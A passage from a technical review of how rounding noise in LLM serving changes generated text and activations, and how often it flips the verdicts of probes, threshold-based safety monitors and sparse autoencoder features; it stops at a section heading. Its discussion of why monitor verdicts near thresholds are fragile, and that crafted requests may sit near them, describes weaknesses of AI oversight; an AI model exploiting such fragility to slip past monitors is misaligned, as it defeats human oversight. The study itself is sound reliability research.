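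AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, which makes the accuracy figure sound more alarming than it should. The reasoning model solved between 11 and 16 of them in the six A100 configurations. On the 500 problems of MATH500, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.0%, although its text differed between configurations on 99.6% of the problems. Most changes in wording do not turn a right answer into a wrong one, so average accuracy over many problems can be stable even when nearly all the texts differ.

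Rounding noise also affects answers generated by sampling tokens at random, as most chat services do, but researchers who sample usually average over several answers, which reduces the noise. With 16 sampled answers per AIME problem, the model's accuracy in bf16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across the six A100 configurations. With 64 answers, the standard deviation was 0.4 points in bf16 and 0.7 in the more precise fp32, so ordinary sampling variation probably explains most of the remaining variation.

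Rounding has more chances to change a token in a long text, and an early change can alter the reasoning that follows. Yuan and colleagues also found that reasoning models often give their top two tokens nearly equal probabilities. On AIME, the Qwen-based model's outputs first diverged after an average of 46 tokens in bf16, compared with 430 in fp16.

Chu and colleagues measured the noise in the keys and values, the stored vectors that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and found that it stayed flat until a token flipped. This does not support another part of Yuan and colleagues' explanation, that small errors accumulate as the text grows. The chance of a flip therefore seems to depend on how many near ties the text contains, and little on noise that builds up beforehand.

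Even in fp32, some flips remain in very long outputs. On the hardest programming benchmark, 24% of one reasoning model's texts and 30% of the other's still differed somewhere across the 12 configurations, usually after thousands of tokens. Khatri's fp32 runs may have shown no differences partly because they stopped at 20 tokens.

### Remedies and what each one fixes

A repeated run can produce different text, or different activations for the same text, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

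| Remedy | Generated text | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | Same at every batch size | Same at every batch size |
| fp32 computation with 16-bit storage | Almost always the same | Much closer, but not identical |
| Verified speculation | Same | Reproducible only in the verification pass |
| Re-encoding one saved text | The server can still generate different texts | Same input, but rounding noise remains unless the batch shape is fixed |

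Batch-invariant kernels prevent batch size from affecting rounding. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 of its model's answers about Feynman were identical. The serving engines vLLM and SGLang now offer batch-invariant modes, and DeepSeek-V4's training software includes batch-invariant kernels.

The slowdown from deterministic inference depends heavily on the model and the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36% when they processed large sets of requests offline. The mode applies to the whole batch, so one request that needs it slows down the others. When one request out of 11 required determinism, total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Zhao and colleagues tested a larger model, for which one decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with their constant-size padding and 88.4 with batch-invariant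 kernels. When few requests are active, most of the computation with padding is wasted, so padding suits large offline jobs better than a server with little traffic.

A mode called "deterministic" or "batch-invariant" may still not be fully reproducible. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit for bit and found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed all 296 batch-size comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 193 or 242 for Gemma-3-4B, depending on the attention kernel. Some of Gemma's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. One of the kernels applies that window only when the longest sequence in the batch requires it, and applying it changes how the kernel divides the work, so other requests in the batch can still affect a request's result. The team's own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than the default modes of vLLM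 and SGLang.

Computing in fp32 makes the noise so small that it rarely changes which token the model picks, but full fp32 doubles memory use and running time compared with bf16. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LayerCast, which keeps the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to fp32 just before the multiplication that uses it. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full fp32. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of the reasoning model's texts diverged with LayerCast, compared with over 90% in bf16. Yuan, Li and colleagues say on their project page that LayerCast is much faster than full fp32, but they give no figure.

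LayerCast reduces the effect of rounding on both the generated text and the activations, but only on systems that use it. A researcher who studies a model under LayerCast therefore works with activations that contain less rounding noise than those available to a monitor running on an ordinary bf16 server with the same model.

**Verified speculation** generates tokens with fast but noisy kernels and corrects them afterwards. In LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' system, the server first generates a run of tokens, for example 64, with standard kernels. It then passes them through the model again in a batch of fixed shape, which always gives the same result. If the two passes choose different tokens, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that position and generates the rest again. It also overwrites the stored keys and values with those from the second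 pass, because noise left in them could change a later token.

Only requests that need determinism incur this overhead directly. In a test where one request in 11 needed it, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 in the default mode. When every request needed it, the server regenerated 0 to 11% of tokens, depending on the workload. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the competing padding method, tested other models and measured much higher rates, 18% for Qwen3-8B and 45% for a mixture-of-experts model, where rounding can also switch experts. With every request deterministic, they found LLM-42 slower than batch-invariant kernels, whereas Gond and colleagues had found it faster on all but one workload. Differences in load may explain part of the gap, since Gond and colleagues saw more regeneration when the batch size fluctuated.

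Chu and colleagues reduce the computation by checking only the steps where the top two logits are close. They had to check 15% to 19% of steps to make the text fully reproducible on two models. But the server never recomputes the other steps, so the activations at those steps remain noisy. A probe that reads activations during fast generation under LLM-42 also gets noisy values, and would have to read the verification pass instead.

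**Re-encoding** is the simplest remedy when a researcher wants to compare activations. The researcher saves the tokens from one run, feeds them to each set-up under test and reads the activations from this new pass. A flip can no longer change the input, so any remaining difference is serving noise of the kind measured at the prompt. Khatri recommends re-encoding deterministically before applying a probe, which means keeping the batch shape fixed as well. The extra pass takes little time because the model processes many tokens at once. Gond and colleagues measured about 0.05 milliseconds per token for a block of 512.

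The new activations are close to those from the original generation but usually not identical, because prefill and decode use differently shaped matrices. When Qin and colleagues made this comparison with vLLM's default mode, the logits matched exactly at only 53 of 384 positions for Llama and 5 of 384 for Gemma. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode, all 384 matched for Llama. One configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode matched at only 3 positions, even though it had passed every batch-size test on the same model. A researcher who needs the exact activations behind an answer should therefore save them while the model generates it.

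## Probes: when a classifier's verdict changes

If two runs process the same tokens, their activations differ only by rounding noise. Only the part of that noise along a linear probe's weight vector w changes the probe's score, so even large noise at right angles to w has no effect.

### The flip condition and the flip rate

Let s = w·h + b be an example's score in the first run, and δ the difference between its activations in the two runs. The score in the second run is s + w·δ. The verdict flips only if the noise pushes the score towards zero and is larger than the score itself:

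|w·δ| > |s|, with w·δ and s of opposite sign

To find the share of examples that flip, suppose that noise adds the same small positive amount n to every score. Only the examples with scores between −n and 0 cross the boundary. If p(0) is the density of scores at the boundary (the share of examples per unit of score), that band holds about p(0)·n of them. A negative shift does the same from the other side. Averaging over the noise gives

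flip rate ≈ p(0) × mean |w·δ|

The formula assumes that the noise is small and unrelated to the score.

For an activation with 4,096 entries and a length of 100, noise of 1% has length 1. If the noise is isotropic, its component along a w of length 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and a mean absolute value about 0.8 times that, or 0.0125. If 5% of examples have scores in a band one unit wide around the boundary, p(0) is 0.05 and the flip rate is 0.05 × 0.0125, or about 0.06%.

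Real serving noise is larger in some directions than in others, and a useful probe may well read a direction where both the activations' variance and the noise are large. If the noise along w is 0.32, the figure for a direction that carries 10% of the data's variance, the same density gives a flip rate of 1.3%. A researcher therefore has to measure the noise along w, by recording activations for the same texts at two batch sizes and computing w·δ for each text. If the probe rescales every entry of h before applying the weights, as many do, δ needs the same rescaling. A probe with hidden layers has no single w, but comparing its scores in the two runs gives the same information.

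For a single example, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ along w gives a flip probability of

P(flip) = Φ(−|s| / σ)

This is 16% for a score one σ from the boundary, 2.3% at two σ and 0.1% at three. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the formula on reward models, which score answers numerically so that a training system can pick the better of two. They quantized the models to 4 bits, a much larger change than serving noise. In all 30 settings, at least 89% of the flips had margins below two σ, and the formula predicted somewhat more flips than occurred. It failed for language models that judge by choosing "A" or "B", one of which flipped 37.6% of its decisions against a predicted 23.6%. The formula is a reasonable guide for classifiers that output one score, but not for every model that makes a binary choice.

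### Verdicts at the prompt and during generation

Khatri trained probes to separate positive from negative film reviews, and spam from ordinary text messages. Some were linear (logistic regression) and others were small networks with one or three hidden layers. Khatri trained each probe at batch size 4 on one combination of model, task, layer, token position and number format. This produced 768 usable probes. Running each on activations from the other configurations gave 5,568 transfers.

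At the last prompt token, accuracy stayed the same in 74% of 1,392 transfers and never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 film reviews in the test set. At generated tokens, accuracy changed in most transfers, by up to 2.35 points.

Khatri also applied the same probe to both runs' activations and compared the verdicts one by one. This comparison used probes trained on fp32 activations from the final layer. Each row of the table pools 488,070 pairs of verdicts across all the changes of batch size and format:

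| Token that the probe reads | Flips, all texts | Flips where generated tokens matched | Flips where they diverged | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

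At the prompt, the unrounded flip rate is 0.076%, or one verdict in 1,300. This average includes comparisons in fp16 and fp32, which are much less noisy than bf16. When only the batch size changed, 0.018% of prompt verdicts flipped in fp16 and 0.14%, or one in 700, flipped in bf16. The bf16 rate is the better estimate for an ordinary bf16 server.

These rates agree with the formula. The density of scores at the boundary hardly depends on the format, so the flip rate should be proportional to the noise. bf16 noise is about eight times fp16 noise, and bf16 caused 7.9 times as many flips, although the bf16 figure also includes Gemma.

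In fp32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts across the four positions. The noise in these runs was at least 10,000 times smaller than in bf16, so the formula predicts well under one flip. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers from scratch and found that changing the batch size in fp32 changed none of 226,104 labels. In bf16, 30.6% of labels flipped where the top two classes were less than 0.01 apart, compared with 0.18% where they were at least 0.25 apart.

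At the 20th generated token, about 96% of the flips came from the one-fifth of comparisons in which the generated texts had diverged. The probe was about as accurate on diverged text as on matching text, so divergence did not make its task harder. If two readings were each right 88% of the time and their errors were independent, they would disagree on 21% of examples. The measured rate was 12.9%, so the two readings still share many of their errors.

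The flip rate in the diverged column rises from 3.75% to 12.87% mostly because of how Khatri defines the column. A pair of texts counts as diverged if its tokens differ at any of the four recorded positions, but only a third of these pairs had differed by the 5th token. If nearly all the flips at that token came from that third, its flip rate was already about 11%, so the rise is weak evidence that verdicts become less stable the longer two texts have been apart.

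Even where the tokens matched, the rate at generated tokens was about twice the rate at the prompt. Some of these texts may have differed at tokens between the recorded positions. The probes were also less accurate at later tokens (87.7% on matching texts at token 20, versus 94.6% at the prompt), so more of their scores were probably close to the decision boundary.

### Why accuracy hides most of the changes

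In a task with two classes, every flip either turns a right verdict into a wrong one or a wrong verdict into a right one. If a verdicts get worse and b get better among n examples, then

share of verdicts changed = (a + b) / n
change in accuracy = |a − b| / n

If a probe changes 28 of 1,000 verdicts, 15 from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 points even though 2.8% of its verdicts changed. In Khatri's data, the changes were split almost evenly between the two directions. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed from class 0 to class 1 and 6,813 changed from class 1 to class 0. The share of changed verdicts was therefore twice the change in accuracy at the prompt and nine times the change at token 20.

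These factors depend on the size of the test set. If each of N flips is equally likely to help or hurt, the difference between a and b is typically about 0.8√N, so the number of flips is about 1.25√N times the net change. The test sets had about 1,000 examples, with fewer than one flip per comparison at the prompt and about 26 at token 20. With 100 times as many examples and the same flip rate, the factor would be ten times as large.

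In an extreme case reported by Shewale and colleagues, quantizing one reward model changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions (4%) but lowered its accuracy by only 0.03 points. The changes nearly cancelled out, since 60 decisions became wrong and 59 became correct.

Verdicts can flip without changing a probe's accuracy, and whether this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. A researcher measuring how well a layer represents sentiment can still rely on the accuracy figure. But a user is affected if a monitor blocks their request in one batch and allows it in another.

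### Agreement and ranking

The raw share of matching verdicts can also mislead, because two runs agree on many examples by chance when one class is rare. If two monitors each flag 1% of requests at random, they agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each run gives each verdict. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For the random monitors, κ is 0. Khatri measured a κ of 0.999 at the prompt and 0.941 at token 20. The observed agreement at token 20 was 0.972, which implies a p_e of about 0.53.

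AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It does not depend on a threshold. Small noise can reverse the order of two examples only if their scores are close, and most positive–negative pairs have scores that are far apart. Khatri found that AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

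At the prompt, the correlation between the two runs' scores was 1.000 to three decimals, which supports the conclusion that the ranking survives. The evidence is weaker at token 20, where the correlation was 0.961, so many examples must have moved up or down the ranking. AUROC stayed the same because it averages over all pairs, so gains and losses cancel, as they do in accuracy.

### Why the next token is more fragile

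Changing the batch size in bf16 flipped 2.1% of the model's next-token choices at the prompt. That is 15 times the share of probe verdicts that flipped, because far more of the next-token choices are close. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports 62 flips in 32,640 next-token choices when a small Qwen model ran in fp16 with a batch size of 32 instead of 1. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

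Having more classes also tends to bring the top two scores closer together. When Kasa and colleagues changed the batch size in bf16, a two-class classifier changed 2 of 64 labels, while a five-class classifier changed 4 or 5 of 64, even though its logits moved only about half as far. The samples are tiny, but the difference is in the direction the margin argument predicts.

The factor of 15 is therefore specific to these probes and texts. A probe with many borderline examples would flip more often at the same noise level.

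### Monitors with strict thresholds

A safety monitor that reads every request must raise very few false alarms, so its operator sets the threshold t far into the upper tail of harmless requests' scores. The rate formula still applies, with p(t) in place of p(0). The table assumes that these scores follow a normal distribution and that the noise along w has a standard deviation 1% as large as that of the scores.

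| Harmless requests that raise an alarm | Harmless requests whose verdict flips | False alarms that disappear in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 0.021% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.0003% | 1.6% |

Noise adds about as many false alarms as it removes. A stricter threshold makes the overall flip rate look negligible, but a larger share of the alarms then depends on the noise. If the threshold runs through the middle of the harmful requests' scores, their verdicts still flip at the rate in the first row.

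Khatri reports that the share of positives detected at a false-positive rate of 1% changed by at most 0.34 points. This measure normally uses a new threshold for each run, chosen to give exactly 1% false positives, but a deployed monitor keeps its old threshold.

Kasa and colleagues tested fixed thresholds by choosing several decision rules in one serving set-up and applying them unchanged in others. Changing the batch size altered none of 799,620 predicted labels, but it altered a few decisions at other thresholds and a few places in the top 1% of the ranking. Changing the number format also affected these decisions more often than it affected labels. The decisions of a monitor that acts on the highest scores can therefore change even when the labels at the default threshold do not.

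Serving noise flips only close cases, so an operator can recompute just those. Kasa and colleagues ran one classifier in bf16 at batch size 32, then recomputed the 22% of examples with the smallest margins one at a time in fp32. Of 1,274 labels, 44 differed between the two set-ups, and the recomputation caught all of them. For a rule with a fixed threshold of 0.8, recomputing 4% of examples caught 18 of 21 differences.

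Flips among confident verdicts suggest a different fault, such as a change in the model's input. Servers often pad short texts with empty tokens to make all texts in a batch the same length. When Kasa and colleagues changed the amount of padding in front of the text, classifiers based on GPT-2 changed 20% of their labels, because the padding had shifted the position number of every real token. Classifiers based on Qwen3, which encodes the distances between tokens instead, changed none. Where the top two logits were at least 4 apart, changing the padding still flipped 363 of about 121,000 labels, but changing the number format or device flipped none in 3.65 million comparisons.

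Rounding a probe's final score to bf16 can add avoidable noise, because it creates ties between scores just as it does between logits. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) reports that, with bf16 scoring, a standard measure of ranking quality varied over a range of 10 points out of 100 for one small model that ranks search results. Computing the scores in fp32 removed most of this variation. A probe's score is a single dot product, so computing it in fp32 takes almost no extra compute.

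### Nearest-neighbour readouts

Some readouts have no fixed boundary. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores labelled activations and gives a new activation the majority label of the k closest. Its verdict depends on which examples are in that set, and noise changes the set when the kth and (k+1)th closest examples are almost equally far from the new activation.

Khatri measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neighbours they share divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both. Replacing one neighbour in a list of ten leaves 9 shared out of 11, an overlap of 82%. The overlap between bf16 runs at the prompt averaged 95%, so roughly one list in four had a neighbour replaced. Shorter lists were less stable, with an overlap of 94.2% for five neighbours and 95.9% for fifty. By the 20th generated token, where many of the texts had diverged, these figures had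 fallen to 43.5% and 50.6%.

A changed list of neighbours does not always change the classifier's verdict. Replacing one neighbour can flip a vote of 6 to 5 but not a vote of 9 to 1. A classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour changes its verdict whenever the new neighbour has a different label. Khatri compared the lists but did not train such classifiers, so their flip rate is unknown.

Document search uses the same operation. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) ran a system that turns passages into vectors and retrieves the six passages that best match a question. Moving the system to a different GPU model slightly changed every document's vectors, and the retrieved passages changed for 126 of 776 items (16%). Rounding in the vectors may not explain all of these changes, because the text the system read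 from scanned pages also changed in 10 of the 337 documents.

The search step doesn't have to add noise. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) fixed the random seeds and the number of threads, and repeated searches over identical stored vectors gave identical results every time, even with approximate search methods. Suzuki found that another approximate search library, at its default settings, gave reproducible results only when a single thread added the vectors in a fixed order. A researcher who wants to isolate serving noise in a nearest-neighbour readout should therefore use exact search.

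### Probes that combine many tokens

Khatri's probes each read one token, but a monitor may combine scores from all the tokens in a text. If it averages the scores of T tokens, independent errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T, but errors shared across tokens do not. If it uses the highest score instead, noise on one token can be enough to change the verdict.

Noise accumulates when a classifier adds up a score for every token. Kasa and colleagues prove that if each token's contribution moves by at most ε, the sum over L tokens can move by up to Lε. They tested such classifiers on 256 film reviews cut to different lengths. As the length rose from 32 to 256 tokens, the largest change in a logit between batch sizes in bf16 rose from 0.41 to 1.53, and the number of flips rose from 2 to 7. The noise grew 3.7-fold, which is more than the 2.8-fold growth that unrelated errors would give but well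 below the eightfold worst case.

None of this helps if the model generates different text in the two runs. After the texts diverge, most of the later scores are for different tokens, so their average is for a different answer.

### How far the results carry

Probes were up to 99% accurate at the prompt on the easy spam task, but about 86% accurate on the harder film reviews. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained safety probes on Llama-3.1-8B to detect harmful content and reached F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. By this rough comparison, two of these tasks are about as hard as the film reviews. But neither accuracy nor F1 shows what share of scores fall near a monitor's threshold, and no one has yet reported how often serving noise flips the verdicts of such probes. Requests that attackers design to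 look harmless may also lie closer to the threshold than benchmark examples do.

Other probe studies often generate text with one piece of software and read its activations with another, usually for convenience, so their probes are trained only on activations from the second. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to detect mistaken tool calls, generated answers with vLLM and then passed them through Hugging Face's Transformers library, because vLLM gave access only to the last layer. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used the same two engines, found small but significant differences in their token probabilities, and warned that these might affect its probes.

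Studies of quantized models suggest that a probe's overall ability to separate classes survives much larger changes. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that quantizing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from fp16 to 8 or 4 bits changed the separation between groups of prompts by at most 4.4%. In *Silent Alarm* (2026), the AUROC of a safety readout changed by less than 0.011 in every model at 8 bits, but by up to 0.086 at 4 bits. Both are aggregate measures, so they don't show how many individual verdicts changed.

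Khatri also trained each probe with only one random seed. Repeating the training with that seed gave exactly the same accuracies, so the training process did not cause the measured differences. This does not show how many verdicts would change with another seed. If retraining with another seed flipped 2% of a probe's verdicts, the 0.14% that flip when the batch size changes would be a minor concern for a researcher who reports one trained probe. It would matter more to an operator who has already deployed the probe, because the seed is then fixed but the batch size can still change.

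## Sparse autoencoder features: when a feature switches on or off

A linear probe makes one decision about an activation. A sparse autoencoder makes thousands, because each latent has its own weights and its own switching point. Latent i first computes an input,

a_i = e_i·h + b_i

where e_i is its row of the encoder matrix and b_i its constant. If noise adds δ to h, the input moves by e_i·δ, just as a probe's score moves by w·δ. With 16,000 latents, a few inputs are likely to be close to their switching points on almost every token. How much a small shift then matters depends on the activation rule, the function that turns inputs into outputs.

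### Three activation rules and their margins

A ReLU latent outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its output changes continuously. If the input falls by 0.01, from 0.005 to −0.005, the latent switches off, but its output falls by only 0.005.

A JumpReLU latent outputs its full input when that input is above a learned threshold θ, and zero otherwise. If θ is 0.5, an input of 0.505 gives an output of 0.505. If the input falls by 0.01 to 0.495, the output drops to 0, a change about 50 times as large as the change in the input. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models.

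A TopK latent can switch off without any change in its own input, because TopK keeps only the k latents with the largest inputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and latents A, B and C have inputs of 3, 1.204 and 1.200, so A and B are on. If noise raises C's input to 1.205 and leaves B's unchanged, C replaces B, and B's output falls from 1.204 to 0.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, write the margin in the same way for every rule, as the distance between a latent's input and the boundary that the input has to exceed:

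| Rule | Margin of latent i | Output lost when it just switches off |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | a_i | almost nothing |
| JumpReLU | a_i − θ_i | θ_i |
| TopK | a_i − (k-th largest input among the other latents) | the input at the cutoff |

In the example, B's margin is 1.204 − 1.200 = 0.004 and A's is 1.8. Many TopK autoencoders also apply a ReLU after the selection, so a latent needs both a high rank and a positive input to switch on. With a large k, the last few selected latents often have negative inputs, so the ReLU turns them off.

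BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, chooses the largest inputs to latents across a whole batch of tokens during training, so that an average of k latents are active per token. After training, researchers usually replace this rule with a fixed threshold. If they keep the batch rule, a latent can switch off because of other texts in the batch, even when the arithmetic is exact.

### Expected switches per token

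For one latent with margin m, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at its input causes a switch with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), as for a probe. Adding up the latents gives the expected number of switches per token. For ReLU and JumpReLU it is

switches per token ≈ Σ_i p_i × mean |e_i·δ|

where p_i is the density of latent i's input at its switching point (the share of tokens per unit of input). If the noise has about the same size at every latent, this becomes

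switches per token ≈ ρ × mean |e·δ|

where ρ is the number of latents per token, per unit of input, that lie at their switching points.

Counts that Huang and colleagues published for one Gemma Scope autoencoder give a rough value of ρ. They used 148 texts, each paired with a paraphrase, and apparently averaged each text's token activations into one. Across the 148 originals, 9,174 latents were on, or 62 per averaged activation, and 918 of them were less than 0.196 above their thresholds. That is 918 / (148 × 0.196), or about 32 latents per unit of input. An average shift of 0.01 would then cause about 0.3 switches per activation, half of them on and half off, and a shift of 0.001 would cause one switch in about 30 activations. Single tokens may have a different ρ from averaged activations.

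The second formula also works for TopK, with ρ counted at the cutoff and the noise measured relative to the cutoff, which also moves. If the shifts at different latents are independent, ignoring the cutoff's movement makes the estimate too low by a factor of at most about 1.4. Switches come in pairs because each latent that drops out is replaced by another.

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how close latents lie to the cutoff in a TopK autoencoder that reads a one-layer language model and keeps 256 of its 2,048 latents. The gap between the 256th and 257th largest inputs had a median of 0.0001 and a 99th percentile of 0.0006. Randomly scattered inputs would give about the same figures at a density of roughly 7,000 latents per unit of input. At that density, an average shift of 0.0001 would cause about one switch per token. The set of active latents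 would then differ on most tokens, although more than 99% of its members would stay the same.

Rounding the encoder's output to bf16 before selecting the top k can create ties at the cutoff, as it can between logits. Neighbouring bf16 values above 1/64 are at least 0.00012 apart, which is more than the median gap. Keeping the encoder's output in fp32 avoids these ties but does not remove the noise already in h.

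Baker and Li also added random noise to the inputs to test a new kind of autoencoder. Even the smallest amount was 80 to 540 times the gap at the cutoff, so their results are weak evidence of how often serving noise causes switches, but they allow a comparison between rules. When two noisy passes read the same activation, the overlap of the active sets (shared latents divided by all latents active in either pass) was 0.29 for TopK, 0.21 for BatchTopK and 0.71 for JumpReLU, compared with 0.07 expected by chance. JumpReLU's fixed thresholds were therefore more stable than rules that keep only the largest activations, though the test covered one small model and each autoencoder had also trained with the noise.

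### Margins under paraphrase

Huang and colleagues tested whether margins predict which latents switch. They trained TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 and had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts. For each text, they averaged the activations over its tokens and recorded which latents switched off when the paraphrase replaced the original. The table divides the latents of an autoencoder with k = 128 into eight equal groups by margin.

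| Margin above the cutoff in the original text | Latents that dropped out | Mean rank in the original | Mean rank in the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.156 to 0.337 | 89.6% | 104 | 133 |
| 0.337 to 0.561 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.561 to 0.875 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 0.875 to 1.31 | 44.7% | 56 | 80 |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 8.0% | 26 | 38 |
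| 4.47 to 62.3 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

The highest rates probably overstate how many active features a paraphrase switches off. The eight groups contain 37,756 latents, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include selected latents with negative inputs, which the ReLU had already switched off. In a separate test at the same layer, the margin distinguished dropouts from survivors with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with about 0.90 implied by the rates in the table. At six other layers, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85.

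JumpReLU latents follow the same pattern. In the Gemma Scope autoencoder, the drop rate was 61.8% for the latents nearest their thresholds and 1.5% for those farthest away.

None of these rates applies to serving noise, because a paraphrase changes the activation far more. In the group nearest the JumpReLU thresholds, paraphrasing moved the average margin from +0.10 to −0.34. The relation between margin and noise does carry over. If serving noise shifted the TopK inputs with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the cutoff stayed fixed, only latents within a few hundredths of the cutoff would be at risk of switching off. The drop rate in the first row would be about 2.6% instead of 94.1%, and in the other rows it would be practically zero.

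Cutoffs are much more often crowded when the autoencoder keeps more latents (k). Huang and colleagues call a cutoff crowded if the k-th largest input and the next largest are less than 0.01 apart. The share of crowded cutoffs rose from 10% at k = 32 to 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128, and hardly changed with the total number of latents. If the gaps are random, these shares correspond to about 11, 31 and 78 latents per unit of input. The same noise would therefore cause about seven times as many switches at k = 128 as at k = 32, or nearly twice as many per selected latent. But each switch should matter less when k is larger, because the inputs at the cutoff are smaller.

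A larger k also improves the reconstruction, so a researcher who picks the autoencoder with the lowest error may pick one with a crowded cutoff. When Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoder to keep the cutoff clear, the share of crowded cutoffs halved, but the reconstruction error quadrupled and rare latents became less stable. A more specific method worked better. It penalises a latent that is on for the original text if latents just below the cutoff come close to overtaking it in the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed on from 46.7% to 55.5%, but it did not help on Gemma-2-9B, whose cutoffs were less crowded. The method could in principle use two runs of one text at different batch sizes instead of a paraphrase.

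### A frozen autoencoder on quantized models

Quantizing a model's weights leaves the text unchanged, so it resembles serving noise more than paraphrasing does, though the perturbation is usually larger than serving noise. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to between 8 and 4 bits. For each model, Duan applied the same frozen autoencoder to the original and quantized versions on identical tokens, 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma.

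For each latent, Duan computed the correlation between its outputs in the two models:

c = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) × sd(y))

Here x and y are the latent's outputs on the same tokens before and after quantization. A latent counts as active if it fires on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, and an active latent "survives" if c is above 0.9.

| Weights | Pythia-70M latents that survive | Gemma-2-2B latents that survive | Mean correlation, Gemma-2-2B |
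|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98.3% | 99.1% | 0.966 |
| 7 bits | 86.3% | 81.3% | 0.943 |
| 6 bits | 62.4% | 51.3% | 0.891 |
| 5 bits | 38.0% | 27.7% | 0.764 |
| 4 bits | 14.5% | 12.4% | 0.494 |

The share of latents that survive depends considerably on the cutoff, here set at 0.9. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80.1% survive with a cutoff of 0.8, 62.4% with 0.9 and 44.4% with 0.95. For Gemma at 6 bits, nearly half of the latents fell below 0.9 but none fell below 0.5, so quantization had degraded them without destroying them.

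A high correlation does not guarantee that a latent is on for the same tokens. If y is x plus unrelated noise, and r is the noise's standard deviation divided by that of x, then

c = 1 / √(1 + r²)

A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to r = 0.48, so a latent can survive with noise about half as large as its own variation. At r = 0.05 the correlation is 0.999, but the latent can still switch on or off wherever its input is close to the threshold. Duan's figures therefore describe a latent's pattern over many tokens, not how often it switches on or off at individual tokens.

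The best single predictor of survival was peak activation, a latent's largest output in the original model. At 6 bits, only 5% of the Gemma latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% of those in the highest quarter. Rarity did not make latents more fragile once Duan controlled for their strength. In the paraphrase results, by contrast, latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations stayed on 58.5% of the time, and the most common ones 95.6%. The two findings are compatible if a latent's stability depends on how far its input exceeds its switching point. In the TopK autoencoders, many rare latents happened to be near the cutoff.

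Duan also removed the smallest weights from each model until it predicted text about as badly as the 6-bit version. When ranked by damage, the latents fell in almost the same order under both treatments, with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that weak latents are vulnerable to many kinds of disturbance, and serving noise is likely to affect the same ones first.

The layer matters as much as the number of bits. The table's Pythia results are for the fifth of the model's six blocks. After the third block, 99.95% of active latents survived at 6 bits and 94.7% at 5 bits. The autoencoder at the third block lost a smaller share of its active latents at 5 bits than the one at the fifth block lost at 7 bits. A tolerance measured at one layer may therefore be far too generous or too strict for another.

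Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, did not reflect the loss of active latents. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% even though 18.7% of its active latents fell below the cutoff. Gemma's perplexity was unusually high even before quantization, at 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with longer context, so the exact survival rates may not apply to Gemma in ordinary use.

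As a control, Duan compared the fp16 model with itself on the same tokens and found a correlation of 1.000000 for the active latents, so the analysis itself creates no differences. This control doesn't test whether latents are stable under serving noise, because the batch, format and hardware stayed the same.

### Serving noise alone

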